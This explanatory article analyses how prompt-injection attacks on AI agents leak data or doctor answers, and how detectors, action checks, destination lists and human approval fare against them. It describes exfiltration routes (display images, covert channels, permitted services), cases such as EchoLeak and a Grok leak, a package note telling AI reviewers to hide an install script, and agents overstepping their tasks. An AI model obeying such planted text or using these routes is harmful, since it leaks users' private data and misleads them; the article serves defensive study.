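In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could lead Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code. The attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the variant. Rehberger acknowledged that the samples were small, and three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But even a few successes prove the attack is possible. Trajectory Labs had not included it among its 72 scenarios, so the demonstration does not contradict the zero in 720.

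Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. Crosley says the company described auto mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. In this view, real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Crosley finds that answer honest but thinks Anthropic should not have marketed the zero figure as a property of the product. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, but it did not say in its release notes whether the changes would stop Rehberger's attack.

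Whether the demonstration counts as prompt injection is also disputed. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first discussed it as a failure of Anthropic's protection against injection. Three days later, Willison accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, and called the demonstration a "confused environment attack" instead. On that reading, it doesn't count against the test results on injection. It still shows a limit of any detector that looks for planted instructions, because, as Crosley points out, the demonstration contained none.

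## Can a detector see a leak that involves no suspicious tool call?

A tool-call detector has nothing to flag when data leaks without an attempted call. A detector that scans the text may still flag the planted instruction behind the leak. If it doesn't, only a check at the point where the data goes out can still catch the leak.

### Why no tool call does not mean no leak

CheckTool treats text as safe if it triggers no tool call. This rule follows from how Yu and colleagues define an attack. In their account, each step an agent takes produces either a tool call or the final response to the user. An attack makes the model write a manipulated tool call, which later leads to the malicious response. The rule would be sound if every attack worked this way, but a response can also leak data by itself, because the software around the model acts on what the model writes.

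Suppose the purchasing assistant already has the rival's quotation in its context when it summarises the supplier's email. The assistant only writes the summary, but the chat window that displays it may contact other servers to load an image or preview a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that such a request can carry private data in the background, even if the model writes nothing sensitive in the chat.

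This kind of leak can happen only if the private data is in the agent's context. If the quotation is in a folder that the assistant hasn't opened, planted text must first get the assistant to open it with a tool call, which a tool-call detector could catch. Some products gather material automatically, so the detector has no such call to catch. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, searches the user's mailbox, files and chats for anything relevant to a question, so private documents and a stranger's email can arrive in the context together.

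### Four kinds of quiet leak

Microsoft (2025) lists four routes for leaking data that researchers have demonstrated: images in a reply, links for the user to click, tool calls and covert channels. Images and links can be grouped as display leaks, because both depend on how software displays the reply. Tool calls need to be split into two types, because the checks have different information about each. In the first, private data travels inside a call the user requested, such as the reply to the supplier. In the second, the agent puts data in a service that it is allowed to use but outsiders can read. Microsoft's example is an application that can write to public code repositories.

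In a covert channel, an outsider learns something just from whether a call takes place. Each yes-or-no signal carries one bit, so a six-digit price would take about 20 signals. The channel is slow for documents, but a single bit could reveal whether a rival has made an offer.

A detector that reads incoming text could in principle stop all four, since each begins with planted text. The other three checks vary more.

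| Kind of leak | Tool-call detector | Action check | Check on the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display leak | No, if the data is already in context | No, because there is no call to judge | Yes, if it covers requests made by the display software |
| Inside a requested call | Only if the text triggers a call in the trial reading | Only if it judges the contents | No, if the recipient is expected |
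| Through a permitted service | Yes, if the text triggers the call | Yes, if the call doesn't fit the task | No, if the service is approved |
| Covert channel | Yes, if the text triggers the call | Unlikely, because the call can look ordinary | No, if the destination is approved |

### Leaks that the reply did not reveal

*Silent Egress*, which researchers at eBay published in February 2026, measured how often an agent leaked data while giving the user a normal answer. The researchers ran the whole experiment on their own equipment, with an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and added its text to the model's context, which also contained a dummy secret. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and recorded incoming requests, so the researchers could count leaks from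 network traffic rather than from the agent's own reports.

The experiment varied where the instruction appeared on the page, how the agent reached the page, and whether the secret left in one request or several. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The rate was 99% when the secret left in one request and 77% when it left in pieces, probably because the longer instructions for sending it in pieces gave the small model more chances to make a mistake.

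The agent's final reply was harmless in 95% of the successful leaks, so a safety check that read only the reply would have missed about 400 of the 423. Checking outgoing requests one at a time also works less well when a run has several. According to the paper, the first request exposed sensitive data in 97% of runs with a single request but only 26% of runs with several. The size of that drop is doubtful, though, because the paper gives a lower figure, 16%, for the first three requests together. That is impossible under the paper's own definition, since any run that counts for the first request must also count for the first three.

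The 95% result applies to checks on replies and does not show that tool-call detectors fail. The agent leaked the secret by calling a web-request tool, which it didn't need because the software had already fetched the page it was summarizing. A trial reading might well have triggered the same call, and CheckTool would then have raised an alarm.

The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on clean pages, and it never contacted the attacker's server. They describe this as a false-alarm rate of zero. The result is good evidence that the planted text caused the leaks, but it is of little use for predicting how a monitor would perform on a real network. The agent had no reason to contact that server when it read a clean page, whereas a company's monitor has to distinguish a harmful address from the many harmless ones an agent visits.

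The researchers acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt contained little besides the tool-call format, and nothing filtered the page. They suggest that more capable models could be at greater risk because they follow instructions more reliably, but results with newer models, such as Trajectory Labs' results, suggest the opposite. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to current products. The blind spot in checks on replies matters for any model that can be hijacked, but how often a reply conceals the attack also varies between models.

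### Whether the user could tell

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured this variation in August 2026. They divided the attack success rate into two parts. An attack counts as covert if it achieves its goal and the agent's final reply gives no sign of it, and as overt if the reply reveals it:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert success rate} + \text{overt success rate}$$

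Lee and colleagues tested four models on 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. GPT-4o read each final reply and judged whether it disclosed the attack, for instance by mentioning an unfamiliar account or an extra step. Its judgements agreed well with those of a second model and of people, although people did not check every condition that included a defence.

The table gives results for an attack that Lee and colleagues designed to leave no sign in the agent's reply. The first figure in each cell is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share that succeeded covertly. The text detector is a small classifier from ProtectAI. The action check, Task Shield, tests whether each proposed call serves the user's task.

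| Model | No defence | Text detector | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% / 36.0% | 12.4% / 7.6% | 11.2% / 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% / 23.8% | 7.5% / 5.2% | 5.2% / 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% / 17.9% | 9.1% / 6.0% | 4.0% / 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% / 38.5% | 6.6% / 4.6% | 20.2% / 17.9% |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks, but in Liu's results the same text detector also flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs.

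The attacks that got past the action check were harder for users to notice. Without a defence, 47 to 80% of successful attacks were covert, depending on the model. With the action check, the share rose for every model, to between 74 and 96%. This may be because a conspicuous extra step is easier for the check to block, and the agent is also more likely to mention it in its reply. A company that relies on an action check shouldn't expect its employees to notice the attacks it misses.

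An attack's success rate alone does not show how often the attack is covert. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an older attack succeeded in 32.1% of attempts and the new attack in 32.5%. But only 2.6% of attempts with the older attack were covert, compared with 23.8% with the new one.

AgentDojo's attacker goals include payments and password changes as well as leaks, and most require a tool call. So "covert" here means hidden from the user, and an action check could still examine the call. The study does not measure display leaks, and it covers only single exchanges with models that newer ones have since replaced. A user might also discover the damage later, for instance on a bank statement.

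### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a display leak in Microsoft's widely used Copilot. Security firm Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider only had to email an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, its reply could send private data to the outsider as soon as it appeared on the screen, without the employee clicking anything.

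Writing for Aim's research group, Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the leak could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails, files or messages that Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how three checks failed. Microsoft's injection classifier passed the email as ordinary business text, a filter on links in replies missed the outgoing address, and a list of approved domains allowed the request because it went through a Microsoft service.

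The leak only required Copilot to write an answer after its usual retrieval, not to send an email, which it could not do itself. A tool-call detector given the email in a trial would therefore probably have classified it as safe, although nobody appears to have run that test.

Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and completed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. Customers did not need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and certain links from incoming outside content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is evidence that a leak was possible in a real product, not that anyone stole data.

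This way of leaking data was already well known. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that its author reported display leaks to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In response, Microsoft generally blocked its Bing chatbot from loading images in May of that year. Two years later, Copilot had a list of exceptions, and one of them allowed data to leak.

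Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes a related flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose emails, login codes and private files after the user clicked a single link. The attack differs somewhat from one that begins with a planted email. Microsoft has since fully mitigated the flaw, but a second silent leak from the same family of products suggests that closing one route at a time may not be enough.

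### Grok and a leak from the provider's servers

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026) described a leak from the web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing an attacker's instruction, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all their prompts from that conversation to an outside server. It did not ask for confirmation or show a warning. Text filters missed the instruction because it was in a form they could not read.

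Adversa reported the problem to xAI on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa could still reproduce the leak on August 19. Adversa, which sells security software for agents, published a demonstration but no success rate for Grok, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked.

Unlike Copilot in EchoLeak, Grok made a tool call to open an outside address. An action check could have compared this call with the user's request for a summary, and a destination check could have examined the address. Adversa recommends requiring confirmation for new destinations and setting an alert for suspicious sequences, such as an agent reading untrusted content, running code and then contacting an unfamiliar server. Such an alert could help when each step looks acceptable by itself.

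The company using an agent may be unable to make these checks. In ShadowLeak, which researchers demonstrated in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email could make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send data to an outside address. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out. The data also never passes through the company's network on its way out, so a destination list there would not help, and the provider has to enforce the check.

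### What a text detector would catch

The best reply to these examples is that a text detector can prevent the leak without identifying how the data would leave, if it recognises the planted instruction and keeps it from the agent. Rahman and Kim's results support this argument, since their dedicated detector flagged every test page that contained a request for a secret.

EchoLeak and the Grok leak show two ways a detector can fail. The EchoLeak email was readable but resembled a normal message to an employee. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, partly because good collections of real injections are scarce. A detector built on a current model might do better than Microsoft's classifier did in early 2025. In the Grok case, the filters could not read the instruction, so a better understanding of business language would not have helped. A detector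 could flag the unreadable passage, but Adversa advises using such a flag only to prompt a review, never to block, presumably because harmless pages can contain unreadable passages too.

A detector can also examine the model's internal activity while the model processes text, rather than the text or the reply. Microsoft's TaskTracker works this way. Such a method could in principle detect that planted text has diverted the model before any call or reply exists. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have.

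Yu and colleagues offer a partial remedy that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Their main module, ParseData, has the model state what information it expects from a tool, in what format and within what limits, then extracts only that information from the tool's output. If the assistant needs just a delivery date from the supplier's email, the rest of the email never reaches it, including any instruction for a quiet leak. But a summary requires the whole email. Yu and colleagues added CheckTool for this situation, so the remedy relies on the tool-call rule where a display leak is most likely.

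### What checks on the way out would catch

An action check would have had a good chance of catching the leaks in *Silent Egress* and Grok, because both involved a web request that wasn't needed to write a summary. EchoLeak involved no tool call for it to check.

OpenAI's Safe Url instead checks web addresses against a record of those already public. A crawler compiles this record without access to users' conversations. The system lets the agent load any address in the record, since it is unlikely to contain that user's private data. If an address isn't in the record, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. The check applies to both images and pages and doesn't depend on detecting an injection, so it can stop a display leak that every earlier check has missed. OpenAI chose exact addresses over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can forward a request elsewhere.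 It also feared that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Safe Url aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it loads. OpenAI does not claim that the page behind an approved address is trustworthy.

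That guarantee does not cover an email to the supplier containing the rival's quotation, because the data travels in the message and not in a web address. For emails, Microsoft relies partly on the user. Copilot in Outlook can draft a reply, but the employee has to approve and send it, and can remove the quotation if they read the draft closely enough to notice it. Microsoft also lets companies label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which would protect the quotation earlier, but only if somebody had labelled it.

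## Can a detector recognise instructions that only change the answer?

A data leak has to reach somebody outside, so a check on outgoing data may still catch it after every other defence has failed. That check can't help when a subtle instruction changes only the answer, as with the supplier's omitted price change. The agent might also recommend the wrong product or report that a harmful file is safe, and the employee then acts on the answer. Permission controls offer little protection here, because the agent is supposed to answer the user.

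Attackers also seem to find it easier to change an agent's answers than its actions. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected planted instructions, mostly from live websites, and tested them on web-browsing agents. When an instruction failed, an automated attacker revised it and tried again, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one attempt worked, for four of the seven models tested.

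| Model driving the agent | Attacker only wants a different answer | Attacker wants a change to files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The original, unrevised instructions worked in at most 4% of tasks. The much higher figures in the table come from many attempts by an attacker who learned after each failure which parts of the goal were still unmet. Few real attackers get that feedback, but the attacker had it for both kinds of goal, so the columns can still be compared. Against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, attempts to change data succeeded far less often than attempts to change the model's answer. Part of the reason may be that an action takes more steps, any of which can go wrong.

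### A package change with a note to the reviewer

GitHub Next gives the example of an agent that reviews changes to software packages. One change makes a package run a script whenever somebody installs it. A second change adds a note to the package's documentation telling automated reviewers to call the package safe and not to mention the first change. An agent that obeys the note does the review it was asked to do but gives the wrong verdict, without taking any unusual action.

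Canary's injection policy catches the note because the note is meant to dictate the verdict and suppress a finding. Its package policy catches the installation script because code that runs during installation is a risk, however it is documented.

GitHub Next cites an attack in which an install script caused real damage. The attack started with instructions planted in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI system read while sorting reports. It led to a compromised release of the coding tool Cline that differed from the previous version by a single line. That line added an install script, which put a second AI agent on developers' machines.

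If the injection policy misses the note, the package policy can still catch the dangerous code in the script. A doctored summary of the supplier's email may leave no second sign of tampering, unless the company already knows what price to expect. The note is also easy to detect because it openly addresses an AI system and tells it what to conclude.

### Detection rates by attack goal

As part of a comparison of fifteen detectors, Liu used the BIPIA benchmark to break down results by the attacker's goal. Liu again set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

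Instructions that set the model an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA material, caught 93% of them. Meta's older Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. An unrelated task usually does less damage than a wrong price, but the low rates suggest that many detectors depend on signs of danger that harmless requests lack.

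Results varied much more for instructions that changed how the model answered the user's own question. The small detector Sheltron caught 87% of these. Qwen2.5 7B, one of two general-purpose models Liu used as judges, caught 1%, although it caught 61% of one kind of attack involving code and 69% of the other.

The wording of the judge's question probably explains much of this. Liu asked whether the text tried to make the assistant perform actions or tasks that the user had not asked for. An instruction to answer the user's question differently arguably does neither, so a literal reading of the question would let it through. Liu tested only one wording and suggests that asking about changes to the answer might catch more, though the effect on false alarms is unknown. The 1% is therefore weak evidence about what such a model could recognise if asked about those changes.

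Sheltron's 87% may not carry over to the supplier's email either. Liu's examples of this kind of goal are reversing the answer's text and encoding it. A user would notice either one immediately, but a summary that omits one price looks normal.

Some monitors already use a broader definition. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a model the user's task, the outside text and the agent's response. Its rules count text as an injection if it changes the format or content of the output in a way that takes control away from the user's task. They also cover unrelated questions and attempts to send the user to another website. This definition covers the doctored summary, but it is harder to apply than a rule about actions, because some outside text should change the summary, such as a supplier's note that a new price list replaces the old one.

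### When outside text is supposed to guide the agent

Whether an agent should follow an instruction in outside text depends on what the user asked for. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that uses a grammar checker, which returns advice such as using the active voice. The assistant calls the checker to get this advice and follow it, but a detector that flags every instruction would block it.

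The supplier's email has the same ambiguity. A request to disregard last week's price is a normal correction if it concerns the supplier's own goods and the employee wants the order sheet updated. If it concerns a competitor's price and the employee is comparing suppliers, following it would distort the comparison. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a detector that reads only the email cannot tell them apart.

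Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much this matters by sorting AgentDojo's user tasks according to how much they leave to outside text:

- In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request.
- In a task with open details, the user names the action but the details come from outside, as when a file contains the amount and recipient of a payment.
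- In a task with an open action, the user lets outside text decide what to do, for example by asking the agent to complete everything on an online to-do list.

They then added an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds. The only information it received about the defence was how often each version succeeded.

PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacker's attacks succeeded. The rate was 17.3% for fully specified tasks and 54.2% for open-action tasks, in which the user leaves the choice of action to outside text. Two other filters, ProtectAI and DataFilter, also let through about half of the attacks on open-action tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that an attack on such a task can look like ordinary data, so a filter has no obvious instruction to find.

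Part of the difference comes from the agent rather than the filter. Without any defence, the fixed attacks succeeded about twice as often on open-action tasks as on fully specified ones (87.5% against 43.3%). With PIGuard and an adaptive attacker, the ratio was about three to one. The open-action group also seems to be small, since its published percentages all fit a total of 24 cases. If that is the total, 54.2% would be 13 of 24, and the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 72%. The choice of model also matters a lot, since only 4.6% of adaptive attacks got through PIGuard when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

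AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to trigger actions, so these figures don't directly measure doctored answers. But the explanation applies to answers too. The employee's request to update the order sheet leaves the details open, and a request for a summary leaves even more open, because almost all of the answer's content comes from the email.

Tool descriptions also guide an agent, by explaining when to use a tool and what information to give it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ContextLeak* that a malicious tool with a plausible description can lead an agent to choose it and hand over private context. They tested four detectors on 200 malicious descriptions and 200 harmless ones. The detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious descriptions and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. One of the four was designed specifically to scan tools of this kind, so unfamiliar input can't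 fully explain the misses. The malicious descriptions contained no openly hostile instruction and asked for information in much the same way as legitimate tools do.

This attack requires the user to install the malicious tool, and it ends in a tool call that an action check could examine. It is still a problem for detectors that judge text by its form, because legitimate tool descriptions also contain instructions for the agent.

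### Detectors that know what the user asked for

If the meaning of an instruction depends on the user's request, an obvious remedy is to show the detector the request. There is fairly good evidence that this helps when the attacker wants the agent to take an action.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small detector called CAD that judges one sentence at a time and removes those it flags. For sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$ that the agent reads for a request $q$, CAD uses an embedding model $\phi$, like MELON's, to compute two vectors:

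$$\phi(s_j) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(q,s)-\phi(q,s_{-j})$$

where $s_{-j}$ is the document without that sentence. The first vector represents the sentence alone. The second represents how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document taken together. A classifier then uses both to decide whether the sentence belongs there.

The table compares CAD with PIGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more varied tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the attacks came from AutoDojo's adaptive attacker.

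| Defence | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

CAD let through fewer attacks than PIGuard and interfered less with ordinary work. Its training data came from a language model that had been given examples from three of AgentDojo's settings, which probably helped CAD on AgentDojo. The AgentDyn results are more convincing because the tools, tasks and attack goals there were new to CAD. Access to the request may not account for the whole improvement, because the two detectors also differ in other ways.

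Removing sentences is itself risky when the user wants a summary. If CAD wrongly flags the sentence announcing a price change, the agent never reads it, and the employee gets the same incomplete summary an attacker might have wanted. CAD also has trouble with an instruction inside a sentence the task needs, because it must keep or remove the whole sentence.

AlignSentinel compares outside text with the user's request by examining a model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. A classifier uses these weights to sort the text into three groups: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. The grammar checker's advice belongs in the second group. On a benchmark built for this purpose, the classifier's false-alarm and miss rates for tool outputs were at most 1% in each of eight fields.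 Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of the conflicting instructions in the same test.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples, so the near-perfect scores partly reflect how similar the two sets are. AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of an independent benchmark, which is better evidence. But these tests mostly use instructions that pull the model away from its task. An instruction to keep a summary short and leave out the prices could look like advice on how to do the task, much like the grammar checker's.

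Developers can also train the agent to make the comparison. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained two small open models to reason after each tool output about whether their next action followed from the user's request. They ran six adaptive attacks on 40 vulnerable AgentDojo cases per model. After the training, the average attack success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.9% for one model and from 14.2% to 3.8% for the other. The models completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. With PIGuard in front of the untrained models, the attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defence.

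The trained models sometimes rejected outside data that the task needed. They also sometimes correctly identified a planted instruction in their reasoning and then carried it out anyway. Because the training concerns the agent's actions, it offers no direct protection when the agent only has the summary left to write.

Giving a detector the request doesn't guarantee better detection. In Liu's tests, the general-purpose judges were given the request and still did worse than the best specialised detectors, and Sheltron did worse with the request than without it. A detector has to learn how to use the request and look for the right kind of harm.

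### Recognising an instruction and resisting it

When asked to check a page, models often recognise planted instructions that they would follow while doing a task on it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify web pages and, separately, to carry out user tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it flagged the same page when classifying it. This favours a separate detector, since a model may be better at spotting injections when that is its only job.

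However, some of these models also flagged a large share of the clean pages, and a model that flags most pages will flag many of the attacks it later follows. Even among the strongest models, catching more injections meant flagging more clean pages. On pages in HTML format, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections and flagged 14% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4%. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own material caught 98% and flagged 1.4%, which fits Liu's finding that detectors work best on inputs like their training data.

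These detection rates may also overstate how often detectors catch subtle instructions. Chen and colleagues started with pages that an existing classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged, and kept a page only if three language models gave it at least four of six votes as an injection. The collection therefore probably missed planted sentences that looked like ordinary content.

A more precise request could make some subtle instructions easier to recognise. If the employee asks only for a summary, leaving out the price might be reasonable. But if the employee asks for every change in price, quantity and delivery date, an instruction to omit the price plainly conflicts with the request, and a detector that is given the request can compare the two. AutoDojo's results for fully specified tasks point in this direction, although none of these studies tested the idea on summaries.

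Precision doesn't help if the email contains a lie. A supplier who falsely writes that prices haven't changed has given the agent no instruction. The agent can report the sentence faithfully and still mislead the employee, so the company would have to check the claim against another source, such as the supplier's current price list.

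## What do permission controls add, and what do they leave open?

Permission controls can't expose a supplier's lie either. Companies usually add them to detectors instead of choosing one or the other. Suppose the company with the purchasing assistant sets up four layers:

- a text screen for every tool output;
- an action check on each proposed tool call;
- a destination list with the company's own addresses and those of its regular suppliers;
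- approval by the employee for any outgoing email that contains prices.

### The supplier's email and the four layers

Any of the first three layers could stop planted text that tells the assistant to email a stranger. The screen may recognise the instruction, although it will miss some that read like ordinary business. The action check relies only on the request for a summary and an updated sheet, which gives no reason to email anyone. If both models fail, the destination list blocks the address. But an email to another regular supplier, for instance to cancel an order, would pass the destination list. It would also need no approval because it contains no prices, so only the two models could stop it.

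A leak is harder to stop when the employee has asked the assistant to answer the supplier and the planted text adds the rival's quotation to the answer. The screen is as likely to catch the planted text as before. But the action check would have to block an email that the employee requested because of its contents, and a check like Anthropic's, which receives no tool outputs, may be unable to detect that the figures came from a rival's file. The destination list allows the email because the supplier is on it. The remaining safeguard is the employee, who might recognise the rival's prices if they read the draft.

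If the data leaves through an image in the summary instead of an email, requiring approval for emails doesn't stop it. Only the injection detector can, or a list of allowed destinations that also applies to the software displaying the summary.

Only the screen can catch the summary that omits the price change, because the assistant calls no tool and sends nothing outside the company. When the assistant later enters the old price in the order sheet, the edit passes the action check because the employee asked for it. The other three layers therefore barely reduce the company's exposure to this attack.

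### How the errors combine

Suppose that, on the same set of attacks, the screen alone would miss 20% and the action check alone would miss 6%. Let $S$ be a miss by the screen and $A$ a miss by the action check. The share of attacks that gets past both is

$$P(S \cap A) = P(S)\,P(A \mid S)$$

If the screen misses 20% of attacks, the check misses 6%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.06, or 1.2%, so 12 attacks in 1,000 get through. But if the screen misses every attack that the check misses, 6%, or 60 in 1,000, get through, the same as with the check alone.

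Anthropic argues that the protection from its two layers compounds because the action check never receives the tool outputs, so planted text can't influence it directly. That removes one cause of shared failures, but an attack that resembles the user's task is still hard for both models to catch. If an email reads like normal correspondence, the screen has little to flag in it, and the check has little to flag in the agent's reply. For quiet leaks of this kind, the true figure is probably well above 1.2%.

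The 6% also has to apply to the attack in question. An action check misses every doctored summary, so the combined miss rate for those attacks is the screen's 20%.

False alarms accumulate as a company adds layers. If a screen flags 1% of harmless tool outputs and a check blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a harmless task with 20 outputs and 20 calls has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

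This multiplication doesn't apply to a destination list. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A destination list always blocks emails to addresses that aren't on it, however persuasive the planted text is and however many times the attacker tries, but it also lets through every email to an address that is listed.

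The two kinds of defence therefore fail for different reasons. A model's mistakes depend on wording and context, so an attacker can keep looking for better wording. A list fails when somebody has added an address that shouldn't be there, when a listed service passes data on to other people, or when a program sends data by a route the list doesn't cover. An attacker whose text fools both models still has to find one of these gaps.

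Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, reports a small test of PRISM, a security add-on for OpenClaw. Fixed text patterns classified 15 of 30 texts correctly, while rules on tool calls were right in all 33 of their cases. The difference can mislead, because Li wrote the cases by hand and the 33 tested whether the software applied its own rules, such as refusing a forbidden tool. Working software should get a perfect score on such a test, but that score is no evidence that a company would write the right rules.

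### What human approval adds

Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude Code is the best available measurement of human approval. Its 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's action check blocked 89%. The testers did worse as a session went on, but the check's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the check allowed. These numbers make it possible to estimate what a person would add as a second layer:

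| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The model's check missed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, as multiplying the two miss rates assumes, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The testers and the model evidently tended to miss the same commands.

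In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People do seem to look harder at the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, rejecting 39% of them, though many of those may have been unwanted rather than dangerous.

The study has clear limits. Anthropic commissioned it before changing the default in its own product. The testers worked in an artificial setting and knew they were being evaluated but not on what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands. In March, its check had done worse on real cases of an agent overstepping, missing 17% of them. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that even in this study, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone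 through.

None of this shows how well an employee would review two draft emails a day to suppliers they know. Approval may work better when requests are rare and show what is at stake. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* proposes asking the user only when it matters, such as when data would reach somebody who couldn't read it before. The prompt would show where the data came from and who would receive it. An employee could then see that a reply contains figures from a rival's quotation without having to recognise the figures. Microsoft gives no refusal rates for such prompts, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

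### Leaks through an approved service

A list of approved destinations usually names services, so it doesn't control who can read what the agent posts there. Microsoft describes a leak that researchers demonstrated in coding assistants connected to GitHub, where companies keep both public and private code. Text planted in a public bug report led the assistant to copy data from a private repository into a public comment. The assistant needs access to GitHub to do its work, so a list of approved domains couldn't have blocked the comment.

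The fix is to label the data, as FIDES does. GitHub's connector for AI agents can now mark material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. A rule then stops any agent that has read both kinds from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public or only on private repositories is not interrupted.

This protection is still experimental in GitHub's command-line assistant. Users have to switch it on, and it doesn't yet cover every tool. The labels are also reliable only if nobody plants text in a private repository. An outside contractor with access could do so, and the software would treat the text as trusted.

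Administrators can reduce the same risk by checking who can read the result of an action. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page advises against letting even a trusted app write anything unless the company can confirm that an attacker won't see it.

### Expected actions with the wrong details

Rules about tools and destinations also miss attacks that change only a detail of an action the user wants. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases around such attacks. In one, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the user names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises 899.99 dollars, but the buyer's evidence gives a figure of 1,074.99. Some versions of the attack only demand the larger sum, while others cite a false refund policy or claim that the displayed figure leaves out a repair allowance. The agent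 has to issue a refund whether or not the attack works, so its choice of tool doesn't show which happened.

Across five models, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, and 15.4% succeeded with a tool-call policy that a language model wrote for each task. A defence that detects and removes planted instructions did better, but its success depended on how the attacker phrased the claim. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when they told the agent what to aim for, and 12.1% of the time when they made a false statement about the current situation, such as the amount already authorised. Newer models have replaced at least some of the five, so these rates may be out of date. The policy's small effect is less likely to depend on the model, because it follows from what the policy checks.

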